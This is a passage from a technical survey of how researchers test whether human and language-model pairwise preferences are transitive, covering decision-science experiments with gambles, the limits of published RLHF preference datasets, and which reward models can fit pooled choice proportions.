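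Of these reanalyses, only Si's two use data from people who compared items one pair at a time and also test whether chance could explain the failures. Snacks and distorted images are both quick to judge, so the results may not carry over to items that take longer to compare.

### Fitting a few weighted rankings

A mixture that fits a win matrix may contain many rankings. Almanza and colleagues prove that 4/ε² rankings are always enough to bring the average difference from the full mixture below ε, however many items there are. For ε = 0.1, 400 rankings are enough. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since their best methods reached a low average error with ten.

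*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum number of groups, g. In the classical linear ordering problem, the goal is to find the single ranking that agrees best with the pairwise proportions. In the paper's mixture version, the goal is to find up to g weighted rankings that together give the smallest total absolute error over all pairs.

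They give an example with four items. Item 1 beats each of the others 90% of the time, items 2 and 3 each beat item 4 90% of the time, and items 2 and 3 split evenly. If everyone held the ranking 1≻2≻3≻4, the total error would be 1.0. If 90% held it and 10% held its reverse, the error would fall to 0.4. Three groups reproduce the proportions exactly, with 50% holding 1≻2≻3≻4, 40% holding 1≻3≻2≻4 and 10% holding 4≻3≻2≻1.

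A positive error in this method may mean only that g is too small. The error is evidence that the proportions lie outside the polytope only if it remains when g is large enough to allow any mixture.

Aledo and colleagues hope to identify real groups of people, including minorities that a single ranking would hide, without seeing anyone's individual answers. In tests on artificial data, their exact method recovered the groups that had generated the proportions. But in the four-item example, another population fits the pooled proportions just as well: 40% hold 1≻2≻3≻4, 50% hold 1≻3≻2≻4 and 10% hold 4≻2≻3≻1. Its largest group ranks item 3 above item 2, whereas the largest group in the first solution ranks item 2 above item 3. Researchers therefore need individual answers to find out which groups exist.

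Their application to real data uses a sushi preference dataset. In the most commonly used sushi survey, people ranked ten kinds of sushi, so the problem with ballots applies here too. A close fit could show how few groups are enough to summarise people's tastes, but it couldn't test transitivity.

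## Experiments in which the same person judges repeatedly

Pooled proportions don't show which answers came from the same person. If a researcher knows which answers came from each rater, and each rater judges all three pairs from a set of three items, the researcher can count each rater's cycles directly. This count includes cycles in opposite directions, which cancel in pooled data.

### Counting one person's cycles

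There is no need to inspect every set of three. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. In a cycle, each item wins once, so no item does. Suppose a person has judged every pair among n items, and item i has won a_i times. It then beats both other items in C(a_i, 2) triples, the number of ways to pick two of the items it beat. Subtracting these triples from the total leaves the cycles, or circular triads:

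circular triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(a_i, 2).

Five items form ten triples. If a person's choices follow a ranking, the items win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, and the number of circular triples is 10 − (6 + 3 + 1) = 0. If every item wins twice, the number is 10 − 5 = 5, the maximum for five items.

The number of three-item cycles is a poor guide to how far someone's preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, and a person who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Reversing that one answer would restore the ranking, whichever pair it is. But preferring 0 to 2 creates only one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, one through each item in between.

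Transitive people also produce cycles by accident. Suppose a rater holds the ranking 1≻2≻3 and slips with probability e on each pair. The answers form a cycle if only the answer about 1 and 3 is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if only that answer is right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The two probabilities add up to

e(1 − e).

If a rater has a ranking but answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently of the other questions, the answers about a triple form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). That is 9% if e is 0.1 and 16% if e is 0.2. The same rater, asked one question twice, gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so when e is the same for every question, the expected share of accidental cycles is half the expected share of reversed answers. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their answers after three days. If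 such errors caused all of those reversals, e was 0.2, and about 16% of the participants' triples would have been cycles even if they all had rankings.

Counting the people whose answers fit no ranking can be misleading when each question is asked only once, as a study of sounds shows. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) describe 46 listeners who compared 12 synthesised sounds, choosing from each pair the one that better evoked human movement. The sounds all came from a motion recording of a cellist's bow stroke, but most lacked some feature of the movement, such as its changes in volume or direction. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 pairs, drawn at random, once each. For 37 listeners (80%), no ranking fit all their answers.

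A listener who judges 30 random pairs completes about 19 or 20 triples. With an error rate of 10%, a listener whose true preferences are transitive would have nearly two accidental cycles on average. By a rough calculation, about three quarters of such listeners would have at least one. Crispino and colleagues assume the cycles are mistakes, and their model estimates the ranking behind each listener's answers. But nobody judged the same pair twice, so the data can't separate mistakes from real cycles.

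### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attempt to find real cycles is an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. It used five gambles, each with one prize and a stated chance of winning it. In an updated version by Regenwetter and colleagues, the gambles range from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. From each gamble to the next, the chance rises by 1 in 24 and the prize falls by $1.40.

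Neighbouring gambles in the series have nearly the same chance of winning, so a person may ignore the chance and take the larger prize. The difference in chance is harder to ignore between the gambles at the two ends, and the same person may take the better chance. The choices then form a cycle. Tversky called this kind of rule, in which a second attribute matters only when the options are nearly equal on the first, a lexicographic semiorder.

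Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, which made this a test of weak stochastic transitivity. A person who changes rankings between occasions can fail that test without having a cycle on any occasion, as the adviser with three teaching buildings did.

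Regenwetter and colleagues tested each person's proportions against the linear ordering polytope instead. Six of the eight people's proportions were outside it, but only one person's were significantly so (p = 0.01), and another's had a p-value of 0.05. If all 18 original volunteers were transitive, the chance that at least one would reach 0.01 is up to 17%, so this is weak evidence for cycles. The size of the violations mattered more than their number. One person violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, all slightly, and had a p-value of 0.34, while another violated only one and had a p-value of 0.20.

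Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under a correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with demonstrating intransitivity or irrational choice.

They then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. Each student judged three sets of five gambles, with 20 repetitions of every pair. One set was an updated version of Tversky's gambles, one had cash gambles that were all worth $8.80 on average, and one had gambles for prizes such as paperback books or movie rentals. Including practice and filler questions, each student made 818 choices, and the researchers played one of the chosen gambles for real.

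| Gambles | People outside the polytope | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Of the 54 sets of proportions, 36 lay inside the polytope (the text of the paper gives 23, but its individual results add up to 36). The two significant results belong to the same person and both have p-values below 0.01, which looks more like one real exception than two false alarms, although two is no more than chance would produce in 54 tests at the 5% level.

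The test may have missed other exceptions. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated its power by drawing 1,000 random points outside the polytope and simulating a participant for each. The test rejected 76.6% of them. But random points tend to be well outside the polytope, and none of the simulated datasets landed inside it by chance. Smaller violations are harder to detect. If the true proportions were 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A, with 20 repetitions per pair, a simple test of that triple alone would detect the violation only about 40% of the time.

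The students' cycle counts don't match the test results. For each student and set of gambles, the researchers grouped the first answers to all ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted the cycles in the resulting 200 triples. The two datasets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve datasets without a significant violation had more than 29, and six of those were inside the polytope. Guessing throughout would produce about 50 cycles. In the set of gambles with equal average values, three people without a significant violation had 49, 51 and 55 cycles, so they may not have cared which gamble they got.

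### Answers that come in runs

Testing one person's proportions avoids mixing different people, but it discards the combinations in which the answers occurred, which Birnbaum objects to. If a person draws a new ranking for every answer, the answers are independent and the proportions contain all the useful information. But the combinations contain additional information if the person keeps the same preferences for a while and then changes them.

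One student in the experiment shows the difference. Among four of the gambles, B, C, D and E, the student chose C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90% and B over E 80%. The polytope test gives a p-value of 0.09 for this student's choices among Tversky's gambles. But Birnbaum found that the student gave all four of the answers above, a complete cycle, in 12 of the 20 repetitions. Someone who draws a new ranking for each answer produces a particular cycle of four items at most 31.6% of the time ((3/4)⁴), so the chance of 12 or more such repetitions is at most 0.8%. Even Birnbaum isn't sure that this cycle was real, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, which gives more chances to find a cycle by luck.

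The answers also don't look independent. Birnbaum compared every pair of repetitions and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, those close together in time agreed more than those far apart. A gradual change in preferences would explain this. In one of Birnbaum's examples, a person weighs probability and prize in a perfectly consistent way, but the weight on probability drifts during the session until the whole ranking has reversed.

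If a person switches between rankings during the experiment, their expected choice frequencies still lie inside the polytope, even if the rankings come in long runs, as long as each pair comes up equally often under each ranking. However, dependence between answers affects the significance test, because 20 answers in long runs carry less information than 20 independent ones. Someone who has a real cycle for part of the experiment and a ranking for the rest may also pass, even though their answers make the change obvious.

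Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) argue in *Reply* that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that their results don't replicate within the same participant. They add that Birnbaum cited an established test with known properties but didn't use it. Birnbaum (2021) answers in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that in the critics' own simulations, a nominal 5% test had a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. In a new experiment in the same paper, answers again depended on time. People reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session but 18.1% between sessions. For 21 of 22 people, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was significant for 15 of them. The assumption that each answer is an independent draw now seems hard to defend.

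### Separating errors from changes of mind

The new experiment used the true-and-error model, which assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a short session but may change between sessions. If each question appears twice per session, reversals within a session measure error, and differences between sessions can also reflect a change of mind.

With three items there are eight possible patterns of answers, so asking about each pair twice gives 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations per session. The model predicts how often each combination should occur from an error rate for each pair and the share of sessions in which each pattern is the person's true one. The researcher fits the model to the observed counts, then fits it again with the shares of the two cyclic patterns set to zero. If the second fit is worse by more than chance would allow, the person's true preferences were cyclic in some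 sessions.

Repetition makes this test much more sensitive than a count of cycles. With error rates of 10%, a person whose true ranking is 1≻2≻3 gives the cycle 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 about 8.1% of the time, but gives it twice in the same session only 0.7% of the time. A person who truly has that cycle gives it twice 53% of the time.

The model has its own assumptions, namely that any change of mind during a session is an error and that errors are independent of one another. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the data violated one of these assumptions and the comparison still correctly showed whether preferences were transitive.

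The 22 people in the experiment were students who took part online in April 2020. (Birnbaum excluded two others whose answers were close to random.) Each gamble paid one of three amounts depending on whether a marble was red, white or blue. One set of three was:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who picks the gamble that is better on more colours therefore has cyclic preferences. The experiment used four such sets of gambles, and every choice appeared twice in each of 30 sessions, 60 times in all.

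For 20 of the 22 people, the most common pattern was a ranking. But seven showed evidence of real cycles at least part of the time, each significant at the 1% level, and 14 showed evidence of changing preferences. Across everyone, Birnbaum estimated that 14% of true patterns were cycles, with 9% in the direction that the colour-counting rule predicts and 5% in the other.

Only one person seems to have followed the colour-counting rule almost throughout, and the cycle was that person's true pattern an estimated 95% of the time. Another had the cycle consistently on two of the sets and a ranking on the other two. A third mostly gave other patterns in the first 21 sessions, then gave the cycle every time on all four sets in the last eight, for a total of 64 identical cycles in a row. No plausible error rate could produce that run.

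This last person would have passed the triangle inequality easily, with S between 1.52 and 1.78 on all four sets. The earlier sessions included many rankings that total 1, and these offset the cycles that total 3. Two more of the seven satisfied the inequality on their overall proportions. Birnbaum's objection therefore applies to real people as well as invented examples.

The 14% is probably higher than it would be for most gambles, because Birnbaum chose these four sets for having produced the most intransitive behaviour in an earlier study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna. The length of the task may also have raised it. By the end of session 21, participants had answered 546 very similar questions, and counting colours is a quick way to answer them. It is debatable whether such a shortcut counts as a preference, but it does produce repeatable cycles.

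### Evidence from response times

People tend to answer faster, and make fewer errors, when they strongly prefer one option. Answers that go against a person's preference are therefore more likely to be slow. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use this pattern to look for cycles that noise can't explain.

In their model, a person has a strength of preference v(x, y) for each pair. Every choice adds random noise with an average of zero, and the person picks x if the total is positive. The further the total is from zero, the faster the answer. The noise can have any shape and can differ from pair to pair. Under these assumptions, the data reveal a preference for x over y if

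p_xy × F_xy(t) ≥ p_yx × F_yx(t) for every time t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Here F_xy(t) is the share of x choices that the person made within time t. In other words, x must never be behind among the answers given by any deadline.

A cycle of revealed preferences rules out every model in which each item has a utility, even if the utilities are noisy. In such a model, v(x, y) is the difference between two average utilities, and these differences add up to zero around any cycle, so they can't all be positive.

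Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give two examples from an experiment with gambles like Tversky's. One person's choices formed a cycle with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but response times did not confirm the last preference, so the method leaves the case undecided. Another person's choices formed a cycle with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and response times confirmed all three preferences.

The method was applied to two existing datasets, one with 60 people who made 960 choices each and one with 30 people who made 200 each. On average, it could determine whether preferences were transitive for 21% of the possible cycles in the larger dataset and 54% in the smaller. The median person's revealed preferences were intransitive for 19.7% of those cycles in the larger dataset and 9.1% in the smaller.

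These rates are less conclusive than the theorem behind them, because the theorem applies to exact proportions and response-time distributions, and the researchers had to estimate both from a limited number of answers. In the confirmed example, the 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin flipped 20 times lands heads at least 12 times in 25% of cases. Some of the cycles may therefore be due to chance.

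The method also depends heavily on people answering faster when their preference is stronger. If the adviser who always picks the nearer meeting place answers every question equally quickly, each favoured place leads two to one at every deadline, and the method finds a cycle even though she has a ranking every day. If she answers faster when one place is much nearer than the other, at least one of the three preferences fails the condition, and the method avoids this mistake.

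A different criterion can classify the same people differently. The team that collected the smaller dataset had used a numerical index to label 18 of the 30 participants intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* that this index isn't based on any quantitative model of choice.

### From gambles to texts

Most people in these experiments seem to have been transitive most of the time. Estimates of how common intransitivity is depend strongly on the items. In a study of 327 people with gambles modelled on Tversky's, Birnbaum estimated the rate of true intransitivity on one set of three gambles at only about 1%. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) first measured each person's preferences, then built gambles on which theories of regret and similarity predicted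 that person would cycle. They still observed only a few intransitivities.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. These people may have had truly cyclic preferences, or they may have changed their rankings during the experiment. Distinguishing the two explanations would require analyzing the pattern of answers within sessions.

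None of these experiments asked people to compare texts. The gambles form a series in which the probability of winning rises in small steps as the prize falls, with both numbers visible, and this difference from texts probably matters. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that in the most frequent cycles, people accepted several small losses in prize for small gains in probability, then reversed them all in one large trade. Several answers to the same prompt will seldom form such a series, so cycles of this kind should be rarer among them.

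Other causes of cycles may be more common with texts. Two answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout at once, and a rater may judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone. Johannes Müller-Trede and colleagues came closer to this situation in an experiment on contextual effects, which deliberately used unfamiliar attributes or missing information. According to Birnbaum, five of its 22 participants had significant real cycles under the true-and-error model, and the same five had failed the triangle inequality.

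The rate for texts could therefore be lower or higher than for gambles. Measuring it would require a study in which raters judge all three pairs from a triple at least twice in one session. Pooled proportions would help little. Suppose raters of texts had cycles as often as Birnbaum's students, 9% in one direction and 5% in the other, and the remaining 86% of patterns were split evenly between rankings that total 1 and rankings that total 2. The pooled S would be 0.09 × 3 + 0.86 × 1.5, or 1.56, which is near the middle of the permitted range.

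## What language-model preference datasets allow and show

Researchers and companies have published a great many human judgments of language-model responses, but almost none can be used to test transitivity. The test requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgment on each pair. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, and others collect judgments in a form that can't contain a cycle.

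### Two responses per prompt

A record usually consists of a prompt, the response a rater chose and the response the rater rejected, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe. Each prompt therefore gives only one proportion, the share of raters who preferred one response to the other, and any value from 0 to 1 could come from some population of transitive raters. Having more raters judge the same pair doesn't change this. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, has several judgments per pair but only one pair per prompt.

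More prompts don't help either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Some of these pairs may share a prompt and close a triple, but language models labelled many of them, and the researchers selected data partly by whether it agreed with reward models that give each response a single score. Such a model never produces a cycle, so it must disagree with at least one preference in every cycle, and selecting data this way tends to remove cycles.

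### Rankings, scores and favourites

PRISM has up to four responses per prompt. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt normally has only one rater. They scored the responses on a scale, and because scores put responses in order, no participant could express a cycle.

Rankings have the same limitation. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each one. For a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef, 14 people ranked a balanced answer (A), one about personal freedom (B), one about culinary tradition (C) and one against eating beef (D). Counting ties as half, 54% put A over B, 86% put B over C and 14% put C over A. S is therefore 1.54, which passes the test, but rankings always do.

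The follow-up study for CoVal came close to a usable design. In it, 982 people ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140, for an average of up to 140 raters per prompt. If the researchers had asked about the three pairs separately instead of asking for a ranking, they could have tested transitivity.

Choosing a favourite is more misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters pick the best of four responses, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports at least ten raters for each of 2,582 sets of responses. Suppose a researcher splits each choice into pairs, with the favourite beating the other three. If N_i people chose response i and N_j chose response j, then

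p_ij = N_i / (N_i + N_j).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with N_i in place of e^(r_i). If six of 12 people choose A, three choose B, two choose C and one chooses D, the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 3 to 2 for B over C and 3 to 1 for A over C, as Bradley–Terry requires. These proportions would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even if every rater had cyclic preferences.

The same paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each, which gives about 5,000 choices per prompt. If each choice had instead been between two of the four responses, picked at random, each of the six pairs would have had about 830 judgments, enough to detect a fairly small violation.

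### Many raters on a few pairs

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. For 50 of the questions, 25 raters compared each of ten pairs of responses. Separately, 25 raters scored each of 15 responses per question from 1 to 5.

Whether the comparisons allow a test depends on how the ten pairs for each prompt overlap. If they cover every pairing of five responses, each prompt would give ten triples in which all three responses are compared with one another, or 500 triples in all. If they are drawn at random from 15 responses, there would be only about 15 such triples across all 50 prompts. With 25 raters per pair, only a large violation would be detectable in a single triple.

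The raters disagreed a great deal, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. Such near-even splits would pass the test whether or not the raters are transitive.

### Arenas

On an arena website, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes. The *chatbot_arena_conversations* dataset from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, contains 33,000 of these votes from April to June 2023. No prompt has three responses, but researchers can treat the models as the items instead. Votes on different prompts may then cover all three pairs among any three models.

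If the site matches models at random, every pair gets the same mix of visitors and prompts, and the polytope test can be run. Disagreement between visitors can't make the data fail the test, but changes in the mix over time can. Models join and leave an arena at different times, so mostly programmers may judge one pair in April and mostly students may judge another in June.

Passing the test would be weak evidence that individual voters are transitive, because a model may win on code and lose on poetry, and averaging over such differences pulls S towards 1.5. The votes came from 13,000 IP addresses, about two and a half votes each, so even with the anonymised user IDs in the data there is little chance of counting one person's cycles.

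| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Raters | Rater IDs released? | Can the test be run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations (2023) | 2 | 1 per prompt | Yes, anonymised | Only with models as the items |
| PRISM (2024) | Up to 4 | Usually 1 per prompt | Yes | No, scores form an order |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 2 | 3 to 5 per pair | No | No, one pair per prompt |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 sets | Probably, since it groups conversations by rater | No, each rater picks one favourite |
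| Infinity-Chat (2025) | 10 pairs on each of 50 prompts | 25 per pair | Unclear | Only if the pairs form triples |
| CoVal (2026) | 4 | About 17 per prompt | Yes | No, raters give rankings |

### The nearest tests on texts

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the polytope or the triangle inequality on human judgments of language-model responses.

The closest human evidence concerns moral judgments. In a 2025 experiment by Regenwetter and others, people compared one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each about a single violation. Wasson and colleagues modelled their study of language models on this experiment and cite it as evidence that human moral judgment is transitive. Two long responses, however, can differ in many more ways than these descriptions. Wasson and colleagues also cite the experiment as an example of combining answers across different items, and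 in their own study such averaging hid many failures.

The language-model results suggest checking whether people's proportions also fall outside the polytope when the majorities form no cycle. In 36 of the 60 sets of proportions, the majorities followed a single ranking, but only 13 of the 60 lay in the polytope, so at least 23 sets failed in this way. Unequal error can cause such failures.

### The same rater on similar prompts

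Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined whether raters agree with themselves. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. The similarity had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

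| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings on similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, so the rates are best treated as rough. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. But 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, response and model on both sides, and these pairs differed by only 35 points on average.

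One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 identical cases gave people no real basis for a preference, and that people had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14.

The PluriHarms rate also needs careful interpretation because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points may be correct. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test of consistency. In those pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

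Repeated ratings of one item can't test transitivity, because transitivity concerns how a rater's answers about three items fit together. If a rater is in a better mood on the second day and adds 20 points to every score, the two ratings of each item would differ, but the ranking would stay the same. Another rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time they are asked, giving perfectly consistent answers that form a cycle.

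The study is still useful for planning a transitivity test. Raters whose opinions shift unpredictably pull S towards 1.5, which makes violations harder to find, but removing these raters changes the population. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A study that excludes such raters should also report results with them included.

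### Rejecting a single ordering

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The models decided which joke was funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and answered each version repeatedly.

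The researchers ordered the items by average win rate. For every three items in that order, they measured how far p_13 fell below the larger of p_12 and p_23, counting zero if it didn't, and averaged the results. To see how large this average would be by chance, they simulated 1,000 datasets from a curve that predicts each proportion from the gap between the two items' average win rates. They fitted the curve allowing any shape that never falls as the gap widens.

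The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain for nearly every model and task, even within a single wording and order. The excess was mostly between 1 and 9 percentage points. A single ordering with uniform noise therefore doesn't fit these models' choices.

Chawla and colleagues describe this as a test of every random utility model, by which they mean only the narrow kind. The shortfall measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so it doesn't determine whether the proportions lie in the polytope. For example, the proportions for KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks have a shortfall of 0.23 and lie inside the polytope, while the proportions 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a similar shortfall of 0.30 and lie outside it.

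They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Component k has weight π_k and its own scores θ_ik, and it tosses a coin on a share α_k of answers:

p_ij = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))].

In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. This doesn't test whether the proportions lie inside the polytope either, because such a mixture can't produce proportions outside it. A test would have to compare the mixture with a model that can.

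Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to pooled human votes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. They estimated 2.57 effective components (95% credible interval 2.48 to 2.67). The effective number is exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the weight of component k. It equals 1 for a single component and 2 for two equal ones. The weights were 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest component favors sparing children and pregnant women, the second favors sparing doctors and executives over them, and the third is harder to describe.

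These weights are shares of comparisons, not the sizes of three groups of people. The votes were pooled, so one person may contribute to several components. A component may also capture mistakes. For four of the seven language models, comparisons of city populations required more than two effective components, even though the question has one correct ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its largest one, although Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States.

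Researchers could test the Moral Machine votes directly. The 50 kinds of pedestrian form 19,600 triples, and they could check the triangle inequality on every triple that has enough votes. The result might not hold for preferences between language-model answers, because people may judge those differently from moral dilemmas.

### The smallest dataset that would settle the question

A suitable dataset for language-model responses would be much smaller than many that already exist. It would need:

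- 20 prompts, each with three fixed responses
- a separate question for each of the three pairs
- 400 raters per prompt, who answer all three questions twice in one session, with the responses swapped from side to side the second time and other prompts in between
- a follow-up question about whether the rater had any preference
- published rater IDs, display orders and times.

If 800 people judged ten prompts each, every person would answer 60 comparison questions, for a total of 48,000. That is about a fifth of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, whose 3,603 participants averaged about 65 each.

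With 400 raters per prompt, the pooled test would have a good chance of detecting an S of 2.10. Asking each rater the same questions twice can also reveal cycles that cancel out in the pool. Suppose raters make errors on 20% of answers, which is probably pessimistic for questions repeated within a session. About seven of the 400 would then give the same cycle twice if everyone is transitive, compared with about 17 if 10% have real cycles.

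That comparison assumes equal error rates across pairs. If all 400 raters held the ranking 1≻2≻3, with error rates of 10% on neighbouring responses and 40% on responses 1 and 3, about 42 would repeat a cycle by accident. Repeated questions would reveal the cause, since raters would reverse 48% of their answers on responses 1 and 3 but only 18% on the other pairs. The true-and-error model can allow for unequal error rates. The follow-up question would help to identify people who had no preference and chose by habit.

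The choice of responses matters as much as the number of raters. If all three responses are nearly the same, raters will mostly guess. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that four responses sampled independently from one model included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the average to 60%.

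Ten of the prompts could therefore use ordinary responses, like those developers train on, to estimate how common cycles are. The other ten could use responses designed to encourage cycles, as Tversky's gambles were. Each response would be slightly more accurate than the one before it but less appealing in length or tone. A single prompt with 400 raters and 2,400 answers might be enough to show that real cycles occur, but not how often.

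## Which reward models can reproduce which pooled proportions

Pooled proportions can be hard for a reward model to reproduce for two reasons. The majorities may contain a cycle, and the proportions may lie outside the linear ordering polytope. Papers on RLHF often merge these two problems, but either can occur without the other, and they rule out different kinds of model. Three items are enough to show all four combinations:

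| p_12, p_23, p_13 | S | Majority cycle? | In the polytope? | Bradley–Terry fit | Closest reward ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.6 | No | Yes | 0.68, 0.68, 0.82 | Exact |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Exact |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.2 | No | No | 0.68, 0.68, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4 | Yes | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 |

A general pairwise preference model can match all four rows, because it may predict any proportion for any pair.

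### Fitting one reward

The Bradley–Terry column contains only two different fits. If every pair has the same number of judgments, the scores that make the data most probable satisfy one equation for each item i:

Σ_j P(i beats j) = Σ_j p_ij.

The fit therefore depends only on each item's total share of wins. Item 1 has a total of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 with the proportions 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Items 2 and 3 have totals of 1.0 and 0.5 in both cases. Scores spaced 0.756 apart reproduce these totals, since the logistic function then gives 0.68 for adjacent items and 0.82 for items 1 and 3. In the two rows with a majority cycle, every item has a total of 1, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

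*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that Bradley–Terry scores put items in the same order as their Borda scores. An item's Borda score is the average number of other items that raters place below it.

For 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the fit is off by 0.02 on each pair, and a curve slightly different from the logistic would fit exactly. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, it is off by 0.22 on each pair. No curve that rises with the score gap can fit these proportions exactly, because they violate strong stochastic transitivity. The scores still put the items in the order that the majorities favour, and if unequal error caused the violation, that may be the order the raters hold.

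### Fitting several rewards

Each reward in an ensemble ranks the responses, so an ensemble can produce exactly the proportions that a mixture of rankings can. The proportions 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 need four rewards. One fit puts 60% of the weight on 1≻2≻3, 20% on 3≻2≻1, and 10% each on 1≻3≻2 and 2≻1≻3. The five transitive raters described earlier for 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 can also be used directly as an ensemble.

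For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the nearest ensemble has an S of 2 instead of 2.2. Subtracting a third of the 0.2 excess from each of p_12, p_23 and p_31 gives 0.83, 0.83 and 0.33, so p_13 is 0.67. This ensemble puts a weight of two thirds on 1≻2≻3 and one sixth each on 2≻3≻1 and 3≻1≻2. It misses each proportion by 0.067, less than a third of the Bradley–Terry error. For 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the nearest ensemble gives equal weight to Condorcet's three rankings. It reproduces the cycle, but with majorities of 0.67 instead of 0.8.

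### Pairwise models with too few dimensions

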